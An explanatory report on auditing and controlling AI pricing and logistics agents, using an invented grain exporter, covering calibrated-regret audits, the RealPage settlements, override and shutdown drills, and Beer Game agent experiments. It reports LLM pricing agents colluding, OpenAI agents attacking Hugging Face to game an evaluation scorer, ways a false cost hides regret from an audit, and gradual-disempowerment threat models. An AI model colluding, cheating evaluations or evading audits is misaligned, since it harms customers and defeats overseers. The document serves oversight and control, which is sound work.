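Older learning programs often needed long training, and competitors could exploit them. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that researchers turned to language models because they may avoid both problems. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine language models in markets with two and three sellers. They found that at least one model kept prices above the competitive level in both, and concluded that reading an agent's stated reasoning isn't a sufficient safeguard. It is unclear how often such pricing would occur in real trade. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes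 that earlier studies typically used identical or nearly identical agents in very simplified markets, whereas real competitors differ in their models, instructions and information.

### Measuring what a seller gave up

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose an audit that does not require the pricing program's code or competitors' records. In each round, the seller logs the price it posted, the quantity it sold and the probability it had assigned to each price on its list. The auditor uses these probabilities to estimate what the seller would have sold at the other prices. This is off-policy estimation, the same weighting method used earlier to estimate the cost of sending every cargo to port B.

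The auditor then calculates the calibrated regret, which is how much more the seller could have earned by consistently replacing each price it posted with a better one:

regret = average of (profit at replacement price − profit at posted price)

Each posted price gets a single replacement, chosen to make the total as large as possible. A price can also stay as it is.

Suppose the invented exporter's trucks can carry 100 tonnes a day for farmers, and the optimiser may charge $8 or $10 a tonne. The true cost is still $6.

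| Days (invented figures) | Posted price and sales | Profit | Other price and sales | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | $10, 20 tonnes | $80 | $8, 50 tonnes | $100 |
| Second half | $8, 50 tonnes | $100 | $10, 10 tonnes | $40 |

Replacing $10 with $8 would have earned $20 more per day on half of the days. Replacing $8 with $10 would have lost money, so the auditor keeps $8. The average regret is therefore $10 a day.

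Regret is a sign of collusion because a seller that helps keep prices high usually passes up the profit from undercutting its rivals. A seller with almost no regret has done about as well as it could against the prices its rivals were charging. However, a badly designed program can have high regret without collusion. Hartline and his co-authors accept that such a program would fail the audit, since sellers can easily get better ones. The hypothetical exporter would want to know about either problem.

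### Why comparing with one fixed price is too weak

A simpler measure, best-in-hindsight regret, compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned by always charging the best single price. In the truck example, charging $8 every day would have earned $100 a day instead of $90, so both measures give $10 a day.

Best-in-hindsight regret and calibrated regret can differ when a seller knows something about its customers. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, one seller can recognise buyers who won't pay much. It charges them 0.3 and everyone else 0.66, while its rival always charges 0.66. No single price would earn it more than these two prices do, so it has no best-in-hindsight regret. But it would earn more by charging 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66, and calibrated regret includes that missed profit.

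The 2025 paper shows that the simpler measure can fail even when neither seller has special knowledge. Many common learning programs nearly always post the price with the best total record so far, and a rival can influence that record through its own prices. Hartline and colleagues construct a market in which a rival uses this influence to make such a program charge above the competitive level in a substantial share of rounds. Both sellers earn more than they would at competitive prices, and both sellers' best-in-hindsight regret shrinks towards zero.

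Two sellers can't both charge high prices and have low calibrated regret. But a rival may lead a program with low calibrated regret to charge high prices, and only the rival would then fail the audit. If the invented exporter passes, it has evidence about its own pricing but can't conclude that the market is competitive.

### Prices the seller never posts

The 2024 version of the audit requires the program to post every price on the list now and then. Some sellers have innocent reasons to skip certain prices, since they may prefer 2.99 to 3.00 or avoid the number 13. The 2025 version accepts these sellers' records but makes the least favourable assumption about the missing prices.

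Suppose $9 is also on the invented exporter's list, but the program never posts it. The method assumes that a higher price never increases sales, so $9 would have sold at most the 50 tonnes that $8 sold. The auditor assumes that it would have sold all 50, for a profit of $150. Replacing $10 with $9 then appears to gain $70 a day on half of the days, and replacing $8 with $9 appears to gain $50 a day on the rest. The pessimistic regret is the average, $60 a day, and the exporter can probably reduce it by posting $9 occasionally and logging the sales.

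This is strict, but Hartline, Wang and Zhang prove that no audit that reliably fails sellers with lasting calibrated regret can be more lenient. They also offer a partial solution for sellers that can't supply propensities. If a program changes its behaviour slowly, the auditor can estimate its propensities from how often it posted each price over a suitable period. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to check from the data that a program changes slowly enough.

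### A false cost can hide the regret

The auditor may not know what each tonne costs. Suppose the hypothetical exporter claims a cost of $7.50 instead of $6, and $8 and $10 are again the only prices on the list.

| Days (invented figures) | Profit at posted price | Profit at other price |
|---|---|---|
| First half | $2.50 × 20 = $50 | $0.50 × 50 = $25 |
| Second half | $0.50 × 50 = $25 | $2.50 × 10 = $25 |

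No replacement would have earned more, so the regret is zero and the exporter passes. Any claimed cost between $6.67 and $7.50 gives the same result. If the audit permits regret of up to $5 a day, a claim of $6.34, less than 6% above the true cost, is enough to pass.

The published method makes this easier by testing every cost in a plausible range and using the one that gives the lowest regret. In the simulation with two Q-learning programs, seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only about 0.003 at a cost of 0.3. With a limit of 0.006, seller 1 would fail if the auditor knew its true cost but pass if the range extended to 0.3. The program had not been given a false cost, but its prices looked like those of a competitive seller with higher costs.

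The auditor therefore has to verify costs separately. For the invented exporter, the auditor would check fuel, tolls and drivers' pay against invoices, then compare the total with the cost entered in the pricing program. Hartline and colleagues suggest that regulators could require pricing software from outside vendors to log the entered cost.

It can also be hard to decide which costs to include. If a truck would otherwise have stood idle, $6 may be right. If it could have carried the exporter's own grain and saved the hire of another truck, using it for a farmer costs more, and $7.50 could be accurate. The exporter's dispatch records should show how often that was the case. Office rent doesn't belong in the calculation, because carrying one more tonne doesn't change it.

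### Other ways to control pricing software

Hartline and his co-authors compare their audit with several other approaches.

| Approach | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the code | Can reveal an explicit rule, such as one that copies a rival's increases | Needs expensive experts, may expose trade secrets and reveals little about a neural network |
| Running test inputs | Shows how the program behaves in chosen situations | Covers a tiny share of possible situations, and the program may behave differently in service |
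| Adding a monitoring layer | Corrects prices while the program is running | Every seller has to change its live system |
| Banning the software | Needs no measurement of prices or costs | Also removes programs that lower prices or fill empty space |
| Auditing the data | Needs no access to the program | Needs many sales and reliable costs |

The monitoring layer, which Chassang and Ortner proposed in 2023, is a second program attached to the first. Together, the two programs must keep regret within a limit. The protection depends on which kind of regret is limited, since a limit on best-in-hindsight regret would still permit the manipulation described above.

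An auditor can easily mistake a competitive response to a test input for collusion. Suppose the auditor raises a rival's price in the input and the program raises the seller's. A competitive seller would often do the same, because it loses fewer customers when its rival is expensive. To show collusion, the auditor would have to show that the increase was larger than the seller's own interest justified, which again requires estimates of demand and cost.

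San Francisco has banned automated rent-setting. Minneapolis has passed a similar ban, according to FOX 9's *Property management company, LivCor, to pay $7M to settle illegal rent-fixing lawsuit*. Both laws cover housing. A ban on all automated freight prices would also stop the hypothetical exporter from offering farmers a discount when its trucks have spare space.

### How the federal case against RealPage ended

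Under current American law, high prices alone do not prove illegal collusion. Hartline and colleagues explain that courts require evidence of an agreement, so two programs that independently learn to charge high prices may not break the Sherman Act, the main federal law against price-fixing. Sellers that share a vendor are in a different position, because each has a contract with the same company and may give it confidential data.

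The leading case concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The federal government sued it in August 2024. According to the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the government alleged that landlords unlawfully shared confidential data through the software and agreed to use the software in a way that aligned their prices. It also objected to particular features, such as one that let recommended rents rise above a ceiling based on competitors' data but didn't let them fall below the matching floor.

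RealPage settled in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing, as Fortune (2025) reported. A judge has since approved the settlement, according to WSOC-TV. Its main terms are:

- With narrow exceptions, the software may not use competitors' non-public data when it recommends a rent.
- RealPage may train its models on non-public data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases.
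- Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and must set their own rules for accepting one automatically.
- Limits on price rises and price cuts must be symmetrical, and each landlord must choose its own.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the government may inspect the code.

The judgment lasts seven years, although the government can end it after four. Because the case settled, the court never decided whether RealPage had broken the law.

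The government also pursued landlords that used the software. In July 2026 it proposed a settlement with Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 homes. The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) says Willow Bridge may not use pricing software that draws on competitors' non-public data or pools data from different owners. If it uses another company's software, it must get a certificate of compliance from the vendor or accept a monitor. An operator therefore can't assume that only its vendor will be held responsible for the data the software uses.

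Other claims against RealPage continue. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal settlement made their claims moot. In a private case, 41 landlords and property managers agreed to pay renters $359.9 million while denying wrongdoing. IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* reports that a court approved that settlement in October 2026 and that the renters' claims against RealPage itself are still open. The formula for dividing the money uses estimated overcharges of 2% to 13%, depending on the local market.

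### What the case means for a shared freight vendor

The federal settlement doesn't set rules for freight. The US Department of Justice says that limits on the use of data need an analysis of each industry. It notes that most leases last 12 months, so data that old are usually out of date. But a three-year freight contract signed 12 months ago would still be in force, and a competitor could learn a lot from its price.

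The invented exporter should first ask its vendor which rival exporters use the same software, and what data the software uses to train its models and to set each price. The auditor can check the answer about data with the test for hidden inputs described earlier, by changing a rival's confidential quote in a copy of the vendor's database and keeping everything else the same. If the exporter's price changes, the software is using that quote.

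Many freight and commodity companies also pay for market reports. The US Department of Justice (2026) says in its proposed judgment for Willow Bridge that charging a subscription fee doesn't by itself make information non-public or competitively sensitive. Subscribing to a freight index therefore seems much less risky than giving a shared vendor access to confidential quotes. But an index built from only two or three sellers might reveal each seller's prices, so the exporter should ask how many companies contribute to it.

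### Freight quotes and grain offers

Calibrated regret suits small, frequent freight quotes best. The invented exporter can treat each quote as one round and log the price, the propensities, the cost and whether the customer accepted. Costs vary with the route and fuel price, so comparing markups, such as 10% and 20%, may be more practical than comparing dollar prices. But the published proofs assume a fixed cost per unit and don't automatically apply to markups.

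Even for frequent quotes, the formal guarantee requires a huge amount of data. Both papers show that this number of rounds is sufficient:

rounds = 2 × ln(2k² / α) × (k × highest price / r)² × (1/π + 1)²

Here k is the number of prices, α is the accepted chance of error, r is the permitted regret per unit of maximum sales, and π is the smallest probability the program gives to any price it uses. For the invented truck service, k is 2 and the highest price is $10. The regret limit is $5 a day and maximum sales are 100 tonnes a day, so r is $0.05 per tonne. If α is 5% and π is 10%, the audit needs almost 200 million days.

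The formula requires so much data because it allows demand to change in any way, including ways an opponent might choose. An auditor who accepts stronger assumptions needs far less. Suppose the days on which the program normally charges $10 are similar, and sales at $8 on such days typically vary by 15 tonnes. Then 36 days at $8 would be enough to estimate the average profit at that price to within about $10. If such days make up half of all days, and the program posts $8 on one in ten of them, collecting those 36 days takes about two years.

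Grain offers are much harder to audit, because there are few sales and each is large. At $200 a tonne, one of the exporter's 60,000-tonne cargoes is worth $12 million. Cutting the price by $2 a tonne on a random tenth of its 240 cargoes would cost up to $2.88 million a year, more than half of the optimiser's estimated gain of $5.04 million. The exporter would get only 24 observations, spread across different buyers and seasons.

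The cost of a cargo is also uncertain. If the exporter bought maize at $180 a tonne and could now sell it elsewhere for $195, selling it to this buyer costs $195 a tonne. That figure changes every day and may be an estimate.

Long contracts cause a different problem. The audit treats each round separately, but a low price today may win a customer for three years. The sale then looks like a mistake in the first round, but it may be a sensible investment. Collusion can look similar, because a seller that avoids undercutting a rival also gives up profit now in the hope of earning more later. Hartline and colleagues deliberately count that restraint as collusion, so an auditor who finds regret in long contracts would need other evidence, such as the exporter's own forecasts of repeat business, to distinguish investment from collusion.

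Public tenders give auditors a better opportunity if the buyer publishes every bid. Hartline, Wang and Zhang describe a method by Chassang and colleagues that uses all the bids to calculate what a seller would have won by changing its own bids in the same proportion, and that allows costs to differ between tenders. Suppose the invented exporter bid $200 a tonne in 40 equal tenders, at a true cost of $190, and won ten. If the published bids show that $198 would have won 20, then lower bids would have raised its profit by 60%, and the auditor should ask why the optimiser didn't make them. A true cost of $196 or more would explain it, because the lower bids would then not have raised profit. Margins on grain are so thin that an error of about 3% in the cost would change the finding.

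## Testing whether the operator can still steer, stop and replace the system

Suppose the invented exporter's optimiser has done well in every check so far. It saves $21,000 a voyage, its logs are complete and its freight quotes look competitive. The exporter still doesn't know whether it could change the optimiser's settings quickly, or ship grain next week if the vendor went bankrupt. It can find out by rehearsing both before an emergency.

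Control consists of four abilities. The exporter can test each one against a pass mark that it sets beforehand:

| Ability | Test | Pass mark (invented exporter) |
|---|---|---|
| Say what the system pursues | Staff predict which plans change when a weight changes | At least 18 of 20 right |
| Change a decision | The auditor follows overrides from the planner's screen to the ship | All 60 reach the ship within two hours and last at least a day |
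| Stop the system | Timed drill without warning | No new commitments after 30 minutes |
| Work without it | Staff plan some voyages with the vendor's software off | Average cost within 5% of the adjusted baseline, and one full week a year |

### Predicting the effect of a changed weight

The optimiser prices a day of delay at $20,000, but a day's delay actually costs the invented exporter $27,000. The auditor runs many old voyages at both prices, then picks ten where the plan changed and ten where it didn't. Staff see the cost and expected delay of the best few plans for each voyage and say which choices changed. For the maize shipment from Santos, the correct answer is that the plan switches to the faster passage.

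Someone guessing would get 18 or more of the 20 right about once in 5,000 attempts. The even split matters because if only two of the 20 plans had changed, answering "no change" every time would also score 18.

If the staff fail, the auditor should score the same plans with the stated formula. If the formula predicts the changes, the staff need training. If it doesn't, the software may be following a rule that nobody told the exporter about, such as a preference for one terminal.

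The auditor should also measure how long the change takes. A learned policy may have its weights fixed during training, so changing them means retraining it. If the vendor needs six weeks to do that, the exporter can't use the policy to help a government that wants grain in two weeks.

These test voyages should be unmarked too. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked (SC Media UK, *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*).

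### Following an override to the ship

A ship may keep its old speed after a planner changes the plan on the screen, because the change still has to pass through the vendor's database, the agent that writes to the ship, and the captain. If the destination changes, one terminal also has to release a berth and another has to offer one. The invented exporter's auditor can test this on voyages where a small change, such as slowing down by half a knot, would do no harm. The auditor notes the time at each step and checks the ship's radio track to see whether it slowed down.

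The auditor should keep watching after the override, because the optimiser revises every plan four times a day. Unless someone enters the override in the software as a constraint, the next revision could restore the old speed within six hours.

If 20 overrides out of 20 succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. With 60 successes out of 60, the limit falls to about 5%. Sixty tests a year is a little over one a week, and the planners' real overrides can count towards the total.

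An article on Mondaq advises companies to keep records of human reviews and of decisions that override AI recommendations. The exporter should also record failed attempts to override, because a planner who gives up when the vendor's help desk doesn't answer leaves no override in the log.

### Stopping it without warning

For the stop test, the auditor picks a time, preferably at night, and tells the invented exporter's duty manager to switch the optimiser off. The auditor then measures the time until the last automatic action, which may come well after the screen shows that the system is off. Messages may still be waiting to go out, and a terminal may accept an offer that an agent sent an hour earlier. The ships also keep sailing, so staff must confirm that each one has a safe current order and list every commitment that is still open.

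The time limit depends on how much cost the optimiser could add before it is stopped. At 24,000 revisions a year, it makes between two and three an hour. If each revision can add as much as $50,000 to the cost of a voyage without approval, a four-hour delay could cost up to $550,000, and a 30-minute delay about $100,000. With a lower approval threshold, the exporter could allow more time to stop the system.

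The exporter's own staff must be able to complete the drill. If they need one of the vendor's engineers, the vendor controls whether the exporter can turn the software off. Staff should also practise restarting it, because berths and ships will have changed while it was off. A planner should check the first plans it produces after the restart before any go out.

### Planning without the vendor

If the invented exporter has a 10% holdout, its staff already plan 24 voyages a year. With a good cost model, the average over those 24 voyages is accurate to within about 2.4%, which is enough to tell whether the planners have fallen far behind the adjusted baseline.

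However, the holdout tests the planners on only one voyage every two weeks, and in an outage they would have to plan nearly five a week. The exporter should therefore have them plan a full week's voyages once a year. If the optimiser saves $21,000 a voyage, this would cost about $100,000.

The vendor's forecasts, messages and log-ins should all be off during that week, because a planner who relies on the vendor's estimate of the queue at Alexandria would not have that estimate in a real outage.

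### How a real saving can weaken control

An operator can pass all four tests in the first year and fail them in the third, even if the software has no faults. This can happen because some changes that save money also remove the time, people and contacts the operator needs to control the system.

Buffers give people time to act. Suppose the invented exporter keeps 20,000 tonnes of maize near Alexandria, enough to supply its customers there for ten days. At $200 a tonne and 6% interest, the stock costs $240,000 a year to finance. If the optimiser makes arrivals so regular that the exporter can empty the store, the exporter saves that money. But planners lose the ten days they had to correct a bad plan, and customers run out as soon as a ship is late.

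Planners leave once software does most of their work, and the ones who stay get less practice. *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing*, a dissertation about sales staff, proposes preserving the knowledge of both the expert and the organisation by training a model on each expert's past decisions while keeping the expert involved in decisions that need human judgement. A model alone would preserve what the expert used to do, which may be little help when a new terminal opens.

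Other companies adapt too. If nearly all bookings at a terminal come from software, the terminal may close its telephone desk. The exporter's fallback would then fail even though its planners had kept their skills. The yearly test therefore has to include real bookings with terminals and carriers.

Staff may also stop overriding the optimiser. If the invented exporter's planners changed 12% of plans in the first year and 1% in the third, either the optimiser has improved or the planners have stopped reading the plans. The auditor can find out which by planting 20 faulty plans in each of those years, each with an error that would cost at least $50,000, and intercepting any that the planners approve. If the planners caught 18 in the first year and nine in the third, their checking has got worse.

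Staff who have the authority to intervene may be slow to use it. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* reports that when a pharmacy chain let local managers set prices, they took two months to start, which is longer than many outages last.

### When overrides help and when they hurt

Overriding a system's recommendations can reduce profits. At a retailer of replacement car parts, merchants could override the recommendations of a data-driven tool. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* found that their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. The overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing, but lowered it for mature and declining ones. The merchants probably did better on growing products because the tool had little history to learn from when a product was new, while they knew something about the cars.

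*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two larger experiments at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer where three of the four researchers work. An algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country, and managers can replace it with a deeper one. The managers know about fashion trends that the algorithm's data may not show, but they set the same discount in every country.

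The first experiment covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries for 15 days. Zalando ranked the managers' proposed discounts by the algorithm's prediction of their effect on profit margin, included only the worse half, and blocked a random share of those. Blocking raised prices by 30% and cut revenue by 60%, but raised profit by 237%. The percentage increase in profit is so large partly because these products earned little overall with the managers' discounts, since one group made a profit and the other a loss.

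The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, and blocked managers' discounts regardless of their predicted quality. Among products with an approved discount, blocking it raised prices by about 14% and cut revenue by 38%, with no statistically significant change in profit. Blocking the half of these discounts with the higher predicted quality reduced profit. Thirteen days is also a short time to judge a discount, because clothes that don't sell now may need a larger one later.

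*Automating the B2B Salesperson* describes a model that advised salespeople at an aluminium retailer. The model learned each salesperson's pricing habits and showed them the price it would have charged. Profit on the quotes where they saw this price was 11% higher than in the comparison group, although the model lacked some of the information the salespeople had.

These results support a filter that accepts good overrides and flags doubtful ones. Huelden and colleagues suggest using the algorithm's own predictions to decide which to block, and at Zalando those predictions were informative. But if the invented exporter's optimiser has Alexandria recorded as working normally and a planner knows that it has closed, the optimiser will predict that the planner's change wastes money, and the filter would block the override when the exporter needed it most. A safer rule is to have a second planner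 review doubtful overrides, and to let any override made for safety through at once.

The exporter can't easily copy Zalando's experiments. If planners override 7% of its 240 original voyage plans, it has about 17 cases a year, involving very different cargoes and ports. It can compare each override with the logged alternative and the eventual cost, but it will need several years to learn which planners, or which kinds of override, do well.

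### Three weeks without Blue Yonder

In November 2024, criminals attacked Blue Yonder, which sells software that forecasts demand, orders stock and runs warehouses. They used ransomware, which locks a victim's files so that the attackers can demand payment to release them. Morrisons, a British supermarket chain, switched to ordering manually, and The Stack reported that fruit and vegetables were running short in many supermarkets. Morrisons expected the availability of some wholesale and convenience products to fall as low as 60%, according to TechRepublic's *Starbucks, Supermarkets Targeted in Ransomware Attack*.

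Morrisons' rival Sainsbury's used the same vendor. The Record reported that Sainsbury's had restored its services while Morrisons was still on backup systems, but didn't explain the difference. The shortages at Morrisons suggest that its backup systems couldn't handle the full volume. ABC News' *Ransomware attack on software supplier disrupts operations for Starbucks and other retailers* reported that Starbucks, which used Blue Yonder to schedule its staff, told managers across North America to use manual workarounds. Starbucks confirmed that the scheduling system was back on 11 December, almost three weeks after the attack.

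An earlier attack lasted about as long. In February 2022 Expeditors (2022), an American freight forwarder, shut down most of its systems worldwide and said it had limited ability to arrange shipments. More than two weeks later it was still using backup systems and expected recovery to take weeks more, according to FreightWaves' *Expeditors reports ‘meaningful progress’ in cyberattack recovery*. The company still beat profit forecasts for that quarter, according to FreightWaves' *Expeditors outperforms Q1 forecasts despite being hobbled by cyberattack*, though freight rates were unusually high at the time. A long outage can therefore be less expensive for the company than its customers might assume.

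### Should the exporter keep its planners?

The invented exporter's finance director wants to dismiss its planning team, which costs $1.5 million a year. The director calculates that the exporter would have to arrange about 14 voyages in a three-week outage, and that without planners each would cost an extra $270,000, because ships would arrive late and the exporter would have to hire replacement ships at short notice.

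cost of an outage = 14 × $270,000 = about $3.8 million

expected cost per year = 10% × $3.8 million = $0.38 million

The team costs about four times as much as the loss it prevents. On these figures, the exporter should keep the team only if the chance of an outage is above about 40% a year.

The 10% is a guess, and published figures don't help much. FreightWaves' *Warehouses face $100K-hour downtime risk as cloud outages mount* reports a survey by the warehouse software company Synergy Logistics, in which 84% of organisations had suffered at least one significant disruption in 24 months. But Synergy sells software meant to keep warehouses running during such disruptions, and few of the disruptions can have lasted three weeks.

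A bigger problem is that the calculation treats the planners only as insurance against outages. They also plan the held-out voyages, judge when to override the optimiser, and notice when its plans get worse. The exporter could estimate the value of this work as follows:

| Planners' work (invented figures) | Assumption | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cover an outage | 10% chance of losing $3.8 million | $0.38 million |
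| Run the comparison | The results cut the vendor's fee by $5,000 on 216 voyages, less $21,000 of lost savings on each of 24 held-out voyages | $0.58 million |
| Judge overrides | 30 a year, worth $10,000 each on average after counting the bad ones | $0.30 million |
| Notice drift | 10% chance that a new version wipes out the $5.04 million gain, noticed six months earlier | $0.25 million |
| Total | | $1.51 million |

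The team's value now roughly equals its cost. Each new line is as uncertain as the 10%, and the total would change if, for example, the vendor refused to lower its fee. But leaving a line out means assuming the work is worth nothing.

The table also leaves out longer failures. Suppose the vendor goes bankrupt and the exporter needs six months to hire new planners or find another vendor. If each of 120 voyages cost an extra $270,000, the exporter would lose $32.4 million, more than six times its yearly gain from the optimiser. If the chance of this is 1% a year, the team is worth another $0.32 million a year. That average understates the danger, because such a loss could put the exporter out of business.

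The exporter could keep a smaller team of planners, rather than all of them or none, if that is enough to handle five voyages a week. The yearly week without the vendor will show how many it needs.

### Agents that disagree with themselves

The invented exporter can stop its own agent, but not its suppliers' or customers' agents. If each company in a supply chain uses an agent, one agent's bad order becomes the next agent's input.

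*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) studied this with the Beer Game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much to order from the next company up the chain. Shipments typically take two weeks, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Companies pay for stock they hold and for orders they can't yet fill. Human players tend to overreact to shortages, so orders swing more widely at each step away from the customer, which is known as the bullwhip effect.

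The researchers put a language model in charge of each company and ran the same 25-week game 30 times, with identical customer demand. In this table, the spread is the standard deviation of cost between runs, as a share of the average:

| Model playing all four companies | Average cost | Spread | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 52% | 8,912 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 45% | 8,644 |
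| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending cap | About 1,240 | 12% | About 1,570 |
| Qwen-3 4B after shared training | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

Without a cap or extra training, GPT-5 mini incurred costs 33% lower on average than teams of students who had played the same game, and Qwen-3 4B incurred costs 77% lower. These percentages are approximate, because one implies a student average of about 5,900 and the other about 6,900. GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than either estimate of the students' average, which a company comparing only averages would have missed.

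Long and colleagues call the underlying problem "agent bullwhip". To measure it, they take one week of the game and compare how much each company's order varied between the 30 runs:

amplification = variance of the wholesaler's orders between runs / variance of the retailer's orders between runs

A value above 1 means the agents become less consistent further up the chain. Suppose the retailer's order in week 15 typically varies by two units from run to run, and the wholesaler's by six. The amplification is then 36/4, or 9. The variation also grew over time within a single company, because a slightly different order in week 3 left it with different stock in week 4.

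To confirm that customers weren't the cause, the researchers fixed demand at four units every week. Orders still varied, and the variation still grew further up the chain.

One remedy Long and colleagues tried was to ask the model for 10 or 100 answers and take the most common one, but this didn't make the agents reliably more consistent. They suggest that the model lacked a stable rule for placing orders and tended to repeat the same mistakes, such as failing to count goods already on their way.

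A cap on each agent's total spending worked better. For Qwen-3 4B it cut the average cost by 22% and the worst by 45%. But the researchers set the cap at twice the total customer demand, which they knew in advance. A real exporter doesn't know next season's demand, and a cap that is too low would stop an agent from responding to a genuine shortage. In another of their tests, a budget limit cut the same model's average cost by only 3%.

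Training gave the lowest costs. The researchers simulated groups of complete games, compared their costs, and adjusted the model to favour the decisions made in the lower-cost games. All four companies shared one model during training, so it learned from every position in the chain. After training, each agent saw only its own company's information.

When each company instead trained a separate model on its own costs, the chain performed worse than with no training. The successful version also scored each company's decisions on that company's later costs, so much of the benefit may have come from pooling experience in one model. Competing companies would find such pooling hard to arrange, since they would have to share their order histories.

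The game has one product and a single chain of four companies, and newer models may be more consistent than the ones the researchers used. The hypothetical exporter can still run the same test on its own agent by submitting the same week's data 30 times. It can then examine both the worst plan and the average, and check how much the resulting bookings vary at each terminal.

### If every exporter delegates

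Several researchers argue that people could gradually lose control of whole industries even if each company's decision to delegate is reasonable. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that machine learning will make people better at getting what they can measure, which may differ from what they want. One of his examples is the difference between wealth on paper and effective control over resources.

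In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, imagines competition leading companies to automate their management one after another, because the automated ones grow faster. In time the automated companies trade mostly with each other, in ways people can no longer follow. Switching off one company's system changes little, because a competitor takes over its business.

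*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that companies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation, and that as software replaces the work, people lose some of the influence this need gave them.

In the grain trade, the process might go like this:

1. One exporter dismisses its planners and saves $1.5 million a year.
2. Its rivals have to match its prices, so they do the same.
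3. Terminals close their telephone desks, and nobody trains new planners.
4. The last exporter that still has planners can no longer use them.

Each step cuts somebody's costs, and nobody has to make a mistake or lose track of their own accounts. Some companies may lose track anyway. According to the article on Mondaq, many have put AI into several departments without keeping a complete list of where they use it.

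Competition should punish companies that give up too much control if the resulting failures are frequent and visible, because customers will leave an exporter that can't deliver during an outage for one that can. It is less reliable when failures are rare. With a 10% chance of an outage each year, there is a 59% chance of none in five years. During that time, the exporter that dismissed its planners has a cost advantage of $1.5 million a year, and the one that kept them may go out of business before they are needed. Rivals may also share a vendor, as Morrisons and Sainsbury's did, and fail together.

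Contracts can also protect an operator through rights to its data, approval limits and compensation for outages. But if the contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees, the invented exporter could recover at most $4.32 million. That would cover the losses from a three-week outage but only a fraction of those from a six-month failure. A contract between an exporter and its vendor also can't oblige a terminal to keep its telephone desk open.

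The ability to switch vendors is probably the best protection. The invented exporter doesn't build its own ships or generate its own electricity, but it still controls its business because it can describe what it needs, check what it gets and buy from someone else. An exporter that can move to another optimiser within a month has bargaining power even if nobody on its staff could plan a voyage by hand. It can prove that it can switch by giving a second vendor a tenth of its voyages, but it should ask whether both vendors depend on the same data centre or language model.

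These replies are persuasive for one exporter in a market with several independent vendors. They are weaker when most of the market relies on the same few systems, because each company's fallback then depends on capacity that the others have stopped paying for. The Beer Game results partly support both sides, since separate training worsened the whole chain's performance while a simple spending cap improved it. Neither result shows how a real industry would develop over ten years.

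A port authority could test part of the argument directly by asking every exporter to book its berths by telephone on the same day and counting how many ships the terminals serve.
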